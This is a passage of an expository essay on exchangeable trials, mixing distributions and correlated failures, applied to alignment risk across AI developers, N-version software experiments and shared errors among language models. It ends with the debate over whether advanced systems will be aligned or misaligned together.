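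Skyrms and Jeffrey suggest replacing exchangeability with a weaker symmetry. One candidate suits processes in which each outcome depends on the one before, such as alternating heads and tails. But a sensible person also gives some probability to other patterns, such as heads on every prime-numbered toss. Schwarz argues that a mixture of all these possibilities has no useful symmetry left. His example is Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours sequences that a short computer program can produce and almost never gives two sequences of the same length the same probability.

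Schwarz offers two solutions. One, in the blog post, is to set aside a finite list of patterned sequences and apply the theorem to the rest of the person's beliefs. This works because a coin with any rate strictly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of following a given pattern forever, so excluding the patterns changes none of the probabilities in the mixture. The person then believes that either one of the patterns holds or the tosses share an unknown rate θ, and F describes only the second possibility.

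Schwarz's other answer, in the later paper, is that people with limited memory could hardly avoid such symmetries. Fifty coin tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences of results, too many to store a probability for each. A person who stores a distribution over θ instead may need only two numbers, one of which goes up by 1 after each toss. He conjectures that the brain does something similar, and that chance is an illusion produced by this way of storing beliefs. He offers no experimental evidence. Even if he is right, this would explain why people's beliefs are symmetrical without showing that they ought to be.

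A third answer is that rational people need not judge every sequence exchangeable. Poirier treats exchangeability as a restriction that researchers may or may not find compelling, and Dawid says that many people would accept it "to an acceptable approximation" in many applications. If so, Schwarz's objection counts against the theory that all talk of chance expresses symmetries in rational belief, but it has little force against an analyst who has looked at a particular set of trials and found that their order carries no information.

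AI developers mostly pass that test. Someone could shuffle a list of ten companies before looking at the outcomes, and after a fair shuffle every order is equally probable, whatever that person believed beforehand. (An endless list can't be fairly shuffled, so shuffling alone doesn't give the infinite sequence that the theorem needs.) But the order of calendar years matters, because anyone who expects AI systems to become more capable has a reason, even before seeing any outcomes, to think failures more likely in later years.

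### Frequency, chance and cause

People use "the failure rate" to mean several things. It can be a long-run frequency, which is the share of failures in an endless sequence, or an objective chance, which is the tendency of a single trial to fail. It can also be a causal fact, which is a state of the world that helps to produce failures, such as steel that turns brittle in frost, or alignment being hard. The theorem provides only a long-run frequency and, strictly speaking, only a belief that one exists.

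Dawid stresses the words "with probability 1" in the claim that the fraction of failures settles down. That probability is the person's own, and it doesn't guarantee that the fraction will settle down. For example, one failure could be followed by two successes, four failures, eight successes, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The fraction of failures would then swing between one third and about two thirds forever. Anyone with exchangeable beliefs gives probability zero to sequences in which the fraction never settles down, and would be wrong if this one occurred.

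Even when the frequency exists, it need not be the chance of any particular trial. In Dawid's example, a mint produces coins endlessly. Half of them land heads 75% of the time and the other half 25%. Someone tosses the first coin. If that toss is the first in an endless series of tosses of the same coin, the frequency of heads in the series will be 75% or 25%. If it is the first in a series made up of the first toss of every coin, the frequency will be 50%. Both series are exchangeable, so the theorem gives two rates for one toss, though a toss can have only one chance. A believer in chance might reply that choosing a coin and tossing a chosen coin are different experiments. Dawid answers that the experiment doesn't change when we think of the toss as part of a different series.

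The same ambiguity affects AI. A company's next deployment belongs both to the series of its own deployments and to the series of next deployments by all companies, and the two series may have different failure rates.

A frequency strictly between 0 and 1 can also occur when nothing happens by chance. Suppose 5% of machines contain a hidden crack and exactly those machines fail. The long-run frequency of failure is 5%, but an inspector who X-rayed the machines could give each one a failure probability of 0 or 1. Dawid concludes that probabilities that match the observed frequencies depend on the information available to the forecaster.

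θ also doesn't have to be a fact that existed before the trials began. In Pólya's urn, the share of red draws settles at a value determined by the draws themselves, not by the two balls in the urn at the start. Someone could learn about a coin's θ by examining the coin, but nobody could learn the urn's θ by examining the urn before the first draw. If AI risk is more like the coin, alignment research can reduce the uncertainty before anyone deploys a dangerous system. To the extent that the failure rate depends on choices companies and governments have yet to make, AI risk is more like the urn.

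A causal fact such as the difficulty of alignment is a different case, because it may determine θ only in combination with methods and effort. In Anthropic's middle scenario, for example, the outcome depended on scientific effort, so difficulty alone did not determine a failure rate. The running example assumed a fixed level of effort. The table adds another level, with invented numbers.

| | Ordinary effort | Great effort |
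|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 5% | 1% |
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 5% |

If all developers make a great effort and credence in the hard world stays at 0.2, each trial fails with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018. After one failure, the probability that another trial fails is about 0.03, compared with 0.65 at ordinary effort. We are still just as uncertain about how hard alignment is, but θ now differs so little between the two worlds that the trials are close to independent.

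An outsider who sees only the outcomes has the reverse problem. Suppose she thinks that great and ordinary effort are equally likely, whatever the difficulty, and that all developers make the same choice. Her credences are 0.4 in a rate of 1%, 0.5 in a rate of 5% and 0.1 in a rate of 80%. After seeing many outcomes, she becomes sure the rate is 5%. This could mean that alignment is easy and developers made an ordinary effort, or that it is hard and they made a great one. Her credence that alignment is hard is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, the same as before she saw any outcomes.

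If she then hears that all developers will make an ordinary effort from now on, her probability that the next trial fails should be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20, four times the rate she has observed. She could forecast 5% from the record only if methods and effort stayed the same. To predict what happens when developers reduce their effort, she needs to know why the rate was low.

### Whether the epistemic–aleatory split depends on the model

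These ambiguities affect the split between epistemic uncertainty in the mixing distribution and the aleatory uncertainty that remains once θ is known. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) follows the common practice of calling the reducible part of the total epistemic and the rest aleatory.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two words for too many different things. Some use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, some for the noise in the evaluation data, and some for the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and these quantities can all differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend starting from a decision and a loss, a number that measures how bad each result would be. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects from the action they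 think best, and its reducible part is how much they expect further data to lower that loss. Calculating this part requires specifying the loss, the method of learning from data and the policy for gathering it.

The running example shows how much the loss matters. Let the person observe trials until they know which world they are in.

| Decision about the next trial | Expected loss now | Expected loss once the world is known | Reducible share |
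|---|---|---|---|
| State a probability, with loss measured in bits | 0.72 | 0.37 | 48% |
| State a probability, with loss equal to the squared error | 0.16 | 0.07 | 56% |
| Guess whether it fails, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess | 0.20 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Take or refuse a precaution that costs 0.02 and prevents a loss of 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% |

The last row is zero because the precaution is worth taking in both worlds, so learning which world is the real one would not change the decision. The person is as ignorant as in the other rows, but here that ignorance does not lead to a worse choice.

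Whether uncertainty about a coin's bias is reducible also depends on which coins a person can toss. Before anyone has tossed the first coin from the mint above, its next toss has one bit of uncertainty. Someone who keeps tossing that coin will learn its bias and reduce the uncertainty to 0.81 bits. Someone who instead tosses each of the other coins once will learn that half of those tosses land heads, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the first coin's next toss.

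The split also depends on the probability model. For someone sure that the failure rate is 20%, all 0.72 bits are aleatory. Someone else might also give the next trial a 20% chance of failure, but think that failure is either certain or impossible, and for that person all 0.72 bits are epistemic. The two people still assign different probabilities to an observable event, two failures in a row. The theorem limits how arbitrary the split can be. Once a person has chosen an endless exchangeable series of trials and assigned probabilities to its outcomes, only one mixing distribution fits them. Together with a stated loss, that distribution determines how much uncertainty would remain if θ were known. The theorem doesn't determine which series to consider, and the mint example shows that this choice can change the split.

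Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that the usual calculation of epistemic uncertainty only estimates how much data will reduce uncertainty. It relies on the person's current model to predict the data, and in their simulations the estimate could be far off when there were few observations. In the running example, the estimate of 0.35 bits averages two quite different cases. In the easy world, the person's uncertainty about the next trial eventually falls by 0.44 bits. In the hard world, the person learns something important, that the risk is four times what they thought, but their uncertainty does not fall at all because a failure probability of 80% leaves exactly as many bits of uncertainty as one of 20%.

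Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore want researchers to check a model's uncertainty against outside evidence and to treat that uncertainty as separate from the model's accuracy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead proposes building the outside check into a single measure of risk, with one term for how far the model is from reality and others for its uncertainty. For rare catastrophes, both approaches have too few outcomes to check against.

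## How a shared unknown changes the number of failures

If five developers each have a 20% chance of failing, one will fail on average, whether or not they share an unknown. But a shared unknown changes the probability of each number of failures, from none to five.

### One trial depends only on the mean

If the failure rate is θ, a single trial fails with probability θ. A person who is unsure of the rate should therefore set the probability of failure to E(θ), the mean of the mixing distribution, which is 0.20 in the running example. People who agree on this mean should pay the same price to insure one deployment, even if they spread their credence differently over the possible rates.

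Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, uses nuclear power plant failures to argue against taking the median of the distribution. The median rate in the running example is 5%, because the easy world has more than half of the credence. An analyst who used it would understate the risk of one deployment by a factor of four. Howard shows that the mean is also the right number for any decision made without further information. The spread matters if people can learn something before deciding, or if there is more than one trial.

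### Two trials and their covariance

The covariance of two trials is the probability that both fail minus the product of their separate probabilities of failing. The probability that both fail is E(θ²), the second moment of the mixing distribution, and each trial alone fails with probability E(θ). Therefore

Cov(X₁, X₂) = E(θ²) − E(θ)² = Var(θ),

where Var(θ), the variance of θ, is its average squared distance from the mean. In the running example the first formula gives 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. Computing the variance directly gives the same number, 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.20)² + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.20)² = 0.018 + 0.072 = 0.09.

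An average of squares cannot be negative, so the covariance can't be either. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, gives this proof and adds that yes-or-no trials have zero covariance only if the person is certain of θ. The proof does not cover draws from an urn without replacement, which can have negative covariance, because the urn eventually runs out. Burton and Dabrowski (1992), in *Positive Dependence of Exchangeable Sequences*, proved a stronger form of positive dependence for infinite yes-or-no sequences. It implies non-negative covariance between any two quantities that never decrease when more trials fail, such as the number of failures in the first ten trials and the number in the next ten.

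Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single trial gives the pairwise correlation. If p is the mean of θ, a single trial has variance p(1−p), and

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1−p)).

In the running example, ρ = 0.09 / 0.16 = 0.5625. The correlation ρ is the share of a trial's variance that comes from not knowing θ, which is why 56% was also the reducible share of the squared error in the table of decisions above. It is 0 for someone who knows θ and 1 for someone who thinks that either every trial will fail or none will.

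Statisticians often describe an unknown rate with a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. O'Neill shows that the correlation ρ is then 1/(1 + α + β). If every rate is equally credible, α and β are both 1 and ρ is one third.

Correlation describes dependence less well when the outcomes are not yes or no. O'Neill gives the example of measurement errors that follow a bell curve around zero with an unknown spread. A large first error makes a large second error more likely, but it doesn't change the chance that the second is positive or negative, so the correlation is zero even though the measurements are dependent.

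### Five developers

Suppose that five developers each deploy a system, and all of them face the failure rate of the easy world or all of them that of the hard world. The probability that none fails is

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.20⁵ = 0.619,

and the probability that all five fail is

0.8 × 0.05⁵ + 0.2 × 0.80⁵ = 0.0655.

The table compares all the possible numbers of failures with those for five independent developers who each fail 20% of the time.

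| Failures | Exactly this many, shared unknown | Exactly this many, independent | At least this many, shared unknown | At least this many, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.619 | 0.328 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.410 | 0.381 | 0.672 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.189 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.0064 | 0.147 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.0655 | 0.00032 | 0.0655 | 0.00032 |

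An analyst who assumes independence gives at least one failure a probability of 0.672, when it should be 0.381, and understates the probability that all five fail by a factor of about 200. Whether the disaster is a single failure or the failure of all five depends on the case. One escaped system might be enough for a catastrophe, whereas backup safeguards are lost only if every one fails.

The shared unknown makes two or more failures slightly less likely than they would be under independence, and three or more over three times as likely. Assuming independence therefore overstates the first probability and understates the second. Engineers call a system "k out of n" if it works as long as at least k of its n parts work. Shaked (1977), in *A Concept of Positive Dependence for Exchangeable Random Variables*, derived bounds on the reliability of such systems by comparing dependent parts with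 independent ones that have the same individual failure rates.

If we leave out the top row, each of the last two columns adds up to 1, the expected number of failures. The shared unknown therefore makes the first failures less likely and the last ones more likely, without changing the expected number. This matters to investors when a bank sells the losses on a pool of loans in slices. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (Palaisti, 2026) considers equal-sized slices, of which the third loses its money when at least three borrowers default. With five borrowers like the developers in the table, a shared unknown would leave the owner of the first slice better off and the owner of the fifth far worse off.

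A statistician who regards θ as a fixed but unknown number might object that the trials are independent whatever its value. O'Neill replies that these statisticians still use past outcomes to predict future ones, so in practice they treat the outcomes as dependent. The objection also doesn't justify the independent columns. If the rate is fixed at either 5% or 80%, the probability that nobody fails is either 0.774 or 0.0003, so 0.328 is wrong in both cases.

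### Why "none" and "all" both become more likely

The same change makes both the best and the worst result more likely because of the shape of two curves. One is the probability that all five developers succeed, which is (1−θ)⁵ when the rate is θ. As θ increases, this curve falls steeply from 1 and then flattens out towards 0, so it is convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average point.

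With two worlds, we can see this by drawing a straight line between two points on the curve, at heights of 0.774 where θ = 5% and 0.0003 where θ = 80%. At the average rate of 20%, the line is at 0.619 and the curve is at 0.328. The probability that all five fail, θ⁵, is also convex, and at 20% the corresponding line is at 0.0655 and the curve is at 0.00032.

In the hard world, five successes are already so unlikely that raising the failure rate further barely reduces their probability. In the easy world, lowering the failure rate still raises that probability noticeably. Widening the gap between the worlds while keeping the average failure rate at 20% therefore makes five successes more likely overall.

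Jensen's inequality compares a mixture with independent trials that have the same mean. It does not show that, when two mixtures have the same mean, the one with the higher correlation makes "none" and "all" more likely. Palaisti proves that this holds in a standard model of loan defaults, in which a single factor that follows a bell curve affects every borrower. It can fail in other models, and two mixing distributions with the same mean and correlation can give different probabilities of "none" and "all".

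They can differ because the result of five trials depends on more than the mean and the variance of θ. Multiplying out (1−θ)⁵ gives 1 − 5θ + 10θ² − 10θ³ + 5θ⁴ − θ⁵, and averaging this over the two worlds gives

1 − 5 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.13 − 10 × 0.1025 + 5 × 0.0819 − 0.0655 = 0.619.

The decimals from 0.20 to 0.0655 are the first five moments of the mixing distribution. Howard states the general rule that the probability of any number of failures in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n moments. With one trial, the probability depends only on the mean. With two, it also depends on the variance, and each further trial adds one more moment.

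Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2022), in *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*, use this rule to work out how many credit card holders will default together. Their formula adds and subtracts moments as above and becomes numerically unreliable with about 30 or more borrowers. For larger groups, they assume a beta distribution and estimate only the mean and the correlation. They find that logistic regression, the traditional way to predict an individual borrower's default, underestimates the losses from many defaults at once.

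### The variance of the count and the effective number of trials

The variance of the number of failures K has a simple formula. K is the sum of n trials, so its variance is the sum of their n separate variances and of the covariances between each trial and every other, of which there are n(n−1):

Var(K) = n·p(1−p) + n(n−1)·Var(θ) = n·p(1−p) × (1 + (n−1)ρ).

If the trials are independent, the variance of the number of failures is n·p(1−p), which is 0.8 for five developers. The shared unknown gives any two developers' outcomes a correlation of 0.5625, which multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.5625 = 3.25 and raises it to 2.6.

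Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (n−1)ρ the design effect. A pollster who interviews five people in one household, for example, learns less about the country than from five people in different towns, because members of a household tend to agree. To measure the loss, the pollster can divide the number of interviews by the design effect. The result is the effective number of trials,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

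which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes as the number of independent observations whose average would have the same variance. Five developers in the running example amount to 5 / 3.25, or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding developers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 here. The formula has become common in research on groups of AI models, for instance in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), whose title gives the result for a panel of nine.

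The effective number matches only the variance, so it is easy to misuse. For fifty developers it is 1.75. An analyst who treated them as 1.75 independent developers would calculate the probability that none fails as 0.8^1.75, or about 0.68. The true probability is 0.06. Even in the easy world, where each developer fails 5% of the time, all fifty succeed only about 8% of the time. The formula is therefore a poor guide when a single failure would be a disaster.

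*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar point about majority votes. Suppose that, with some fixed probability, all the agents in a group copy one common signal, and that otherwise they vote independently. The effective number has a ceiling, however many agents join. But the majority's verdict becomes steadily more sensitive to the evidence, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of agents, because the probability that they vote independently stays the same as the group grows.

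### More developers do not average the risk away

Insurers rely on the fact that the average of many independent risks is predictable. To see whether this works with a shared unknown, we divide the variance of K by n² to get the variance of the share of trials that fail:

Var(K/n) = Var(θ) + E(θ(1−θ))/n.

In the running example, the variance of the fraction of developers that fail is 0.09 + 0.07/n, where n is the number of developers. The 0.07/n term comes from chance within each world and shrinks as n grows. The 0.09 term comes from not knowing which world we are in and stays the same for any n.

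| Developers | Standard deviation of the share that fails, shared unknown | Standard deviation, independent at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.013 |

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the mean. With a thousand independent developers, the share that fails would almost certainly be close to 20%. With a shared unknown, it will be close to either 5% or 80%, as the proof of the theorem showed.

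Suppose an insurer covers a thousand bridges built from the new steel, each with a 20% chance of failing, and keeps enough money to pay 250 claims. If the failures were independent, the insurer would run out of money less than once in 10,000 cases. If the steel is instead either sound (5% of bridges fail) or brittle (80% fail), the insurer can expect about 50 claims or about 800, and there is a 20% chance that the steel is brittle and the money runs out. Insuring another thousand bridges built from the same steel and doubling the reserve would leave that chance unchanged, but insuring bridges built from other kinds of steel would help.

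As the number of developers grows, the probabilities that none fail and that all fail both fall, because some developers fail even in the easy world and some succeed even in the hard world. But the probability of widespread failure stays high. With a hundred developers, the probability that more than half fail is 0.20, compared with less than one in a billion if they failed independently.

Even a small correlation between trials is enough to stop their variation from averaging out. Gottschling and Caprio simulate trials that share a common rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 70%. The pairwise correlation is only about 0.05, which an analyst might ignore. In each of their ten simulated sequences, the share of ones settles near its own value, and the standard deviation of the share never falls below 0.115, however long the sequence.

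The uncertainty about θ cancels out when we compare trials that share it. If two groups of a hundred developers are in the same world, the share that fails in each group has a standard deviation of 0.30, but the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of 0.04. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, prove a general version of this cancellation and apply it to AI benchmarks, where it lets a tester estimate a model's score on a whole set of questions from a random subset. Similarly, the failure rate among the first hundred developers would be a good forecast for the next hundred if they face the same θ.

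## Evidence that separately built systems fail together

The example of easy and hard worlds shows how separately built systems could fail together, but its numbers are invented. Real evidence comes mainly from two fields in which people have built many systems for the same task and recorded which ones failed on the same cases. Software engineers did this with programs in the 1980s. Since 2025, several groups have done it with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

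Systems can fail together because they share an unknown, as when nobody knows whether a new steel turns brittle in frost. They can also share a component or a supplier. Two bridges with bolts from one faulty batch are both in danger, even if the steel is sound. Some conditions are hard for any design to withstand, so a great flood may destroy bridges by ten different designers. These causes need different remedies. New bolts fix the problem of a bad batch, and an operator who sees a flood coming can close the bridges, but if the steel is in doubt, somebody has to test it.

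### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers guard against worn-out hardware by installing spares, but a spare copy of a program gives no protection against bugs because it has the same ones. In N-version programming, several teams write the program separately from the same specification, and the versions vote on each answer. The method's leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate teams would rarely make similar errors at the same point.

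John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested a precise form of the conjecture in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million randomly generated inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

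But on two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once. The table uses the published failure counts to compare the joint failures with those expected if the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate.

| Event | Observed, per million inputs | Under independence, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen version fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two randomly chosen versions both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
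| At least two of three randomly chosen versions fail | 37 | 1.1 |
| At least two of all 27 versions fail | 1,255 | 127 |

Knight and Leveson based their statistical test on the last row. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the count expected under independence, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject it with 99% confidence.

If one randomly chosen version fails on an input, a second fails with probability 1.8%, compared with 0.07% when we know nothing about the input. That is a 26-fold increase, although the pairwise correlation is only about 0.02. When failures are rare, the product of the separate probabilities is so small that even a weak correlation accounts for most of the probability that both versions fail.

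Different programmers sometimes made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students made the mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this made two or more versions fail together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input.

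In their reply, Knight and Leveson answer Avizienis and his former students, who blamed the result on casual programming and too little testing. They point out that their programs failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argue that their critics had counted identical faults, which doesn't show whether failures coincide, and had never tested for independence. Researchers in a later NASA experiment ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs, tested for independence and also rejected it.

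Extra versions can still be useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that people often cite the experiment as a reason to avoid N-version programming, although its three-version systems were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Calculated from the table, the improvement is about 19-fold, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. Reliability also varied widely, and some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

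Still, an engineer who wants to claim very high reliability needs to know how strongly the versions depend on each other. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Testing the assumption would require observing joint failures that should almost never happen.

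### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee published a theory that explains such results some months before Knight and Leveson first presented theirs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagine all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion whose programs would fail on x. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input.

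Suppose two programmers, picked at random from this population, work without any contact. On a particular input x, their programs fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input X will arrive next, so we average over the inputs:

P(both fail) = E(θ(X)²) = (E(θ(X)))² + Var(θ(X)).

This is the earlier covariance formula with inputs in place of worlds, and the distribution of difficulty over the inputs is the mixing distribution. The variance is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Otherwise, even programmers who never meet will write programs that fail together.

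Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with five possible inputs. One arrives 99% of the time, and no program fails on it. On each of the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program therefore fails with probability 0.0058, and two randomly chosen programs fail together with probability 0.0037, about a hundred times the probability if they failed independently.

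We can't distinguish hard inputs from hard worlds by observing only one case. Suppose that 20% of inputs are hard, and that programs fail on 80% of the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones. Two programs then both fail on the next input with probability 0.13, as in the running example. Over ten thousand inputs, the differences in difficulty average out, and a typical program fails about 20% of the time. In the running example, the shared unknown doesn't average out, so the failure rate settles near either 5% or 80%.

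Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding versions does not always make a majority vote more reliable. With the same numbers, a single version is wrong with probability 0.20, the majority of three with probability 0.185 and the majority of five with probability 0.189. As more versions are added, the probability rises back towards 0.20, because most versions are wrong on a hard input.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If an input has difficulty θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B, then

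P(both fail) = E(θ_A(X)) × E(θ_B(X)) + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose there are two equally common types of input. Method A fails on 30% of the first type and 10% of the second, and method B does the opposite, so each fails 20% of the time overall. Two programs that both use method A fail together with probability 0.05. If one uses A and the other uses B, that probability is 0.03, lower than the 0.04 for independent programs. To get this benefit, AI developers would have to find and use alignment methods that fail in different situations, instead of all using the two classes that Pachocki described.

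Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus uses differently written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it thought the approach would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch errors in the requirements. All versions share the requirements, so an error there would affect all of them. Knight and Leveson used a specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and they attributed none of the common faults they studied to the specification.

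### Language models from different developers

Language models allow much larger experiments, because researchers can give hundreds of models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

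Kim and colleagues chose this measure since two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. It shows that models make the same mistakes, but not how often they are wrong on the same question. A question with a plausible wrong option could also lead models that have nothing in common to the same mistake, which would make it a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

An older measure, error consistency, deals with the frequency of joint errors. It starts from the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest excess possible. If we treat the two trials of the running example as two models' answers to a question, they match with probability 0.13 + 0.73 = 0.86. Independent models with the same accuracy would match with probability 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The error consistency is therefore

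(0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5625,

which is the pairwise correlation from before. The two always coincide when the models are equally accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined error consistency into a measure called CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and switching to a quite different architecture did not seem to remove it.

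Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with accuracy and also tested for shared components. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong option, and two with the same basic architecture were about 8 points more likely, with the other factors held fixed. Accuracy still mattered after these adjustments. Shared components therefore account for some of the similarity, but accurate models from different companies still tend to make the same errors.

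Outsiders also don't always know which components two models share. When a Meta model that can process images and the text-only model it was based on were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a connection between them. Developers can also share a supplier that plays no part in building their models. If two developers hired the same firm to test their systems, a gap in its tests could let the same fault through at both companies.

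Smaller studies have found correlations of different sizes. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models attempted 500 calculation problems, and the correlation between two models' successes ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, so models tended to fail on the same problems, but not always. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Unlike the study by Kim and colleagues, it found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike than others. It also checked for mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong at once, and concluded that they were not the main cause of the correlation.

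The highest figures come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecast errors can be correlated without any shared flaw. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 50% chance, both will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whatever happens, so the comparison with people is more informative than the 0.77 alone.

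These correlations can reduce the benefit of combining several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen models with independent errors and an accuracy of 75% each would have reached about 98% by majority vote. When models in this test failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

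Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since firms that judged applicants perfectly would also reject the same people.

A model is also a weaker check on another model when the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after adjusting for the models' accuracy. A developer who uses a second model as a safeguard may therefore have less protection than the two separate error rates suggest.

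These correlations are all measured across questions, so they don't estimate the correlation between developers' attempts at a hard problem. Each question with a known answer corresponds to an input in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Kim and colleagues could see how errors cluster because they had more than 12,000 questions of varying difficulty. Alignment has only one actual difficulty, and every model ever tested was built in the same world, so the test results include no sample of worlds in which alignment is easier or harder. Researchers can detect a shared component by comparing models that have it with models that don't, as Kim and colleagues did, but they can't make that comparison for a fact that is the same for everyone.

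Statistical models of these errors do not identify their cause either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents the errors of language models with one hidden factor that affects all of them, plus separate noise for each. The standard model of loan defaults has the same structure. The hidden factor could stand for a hard question, text that every developer used in training, or anything else the language models have in common.

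### Will advanced systems be aligned or misaligned together?

Evan Hubinger has argued that the first very capable AI systems will probably all be aligned or all be misaligned. One of his reasons is that training such a system costs so much that most organizations will adapt an existing one or copy a method that already works. He accepts that adapting a system changes it, but thinks that once the system is general enough, adaptation only directs it towards a task and doesn't change whether it is trying to do what people want. If so, whether the first system was aligned would largely determine whether its successors were, and people could not count on learning from early failures.

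In terms of the running example, Hubinger expects failure rates close to 0 or 1, and so a pairwise correlation close to 1. Five developers would then be only slightly more likely than one to produce at least one misaligned system, but if the first developer failed, the other four would give almost no protection.

Some research on neural networks supports him. Beyond a certain size, larger networks vary less between training runs in their predictions on test data. Goel and colleagues' finding of rising similarity between different developers' models also supports him. However, two models could get the same exam questions wrong without having the same aims, and nobody has established how small the differences between training runs must be to stop mattering for alignment.

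One critic of Hubinger replied that systems might share algorithms but not the data used to adapt them to different tasks, and that alignment depends a good deal on those data. On this view, any claim that systems are alike must say in what respect. The critic still expected most systems to be similarly well aligned, because people would work to make them so. That shared effort would also be a common cause, in this case of good alignment.

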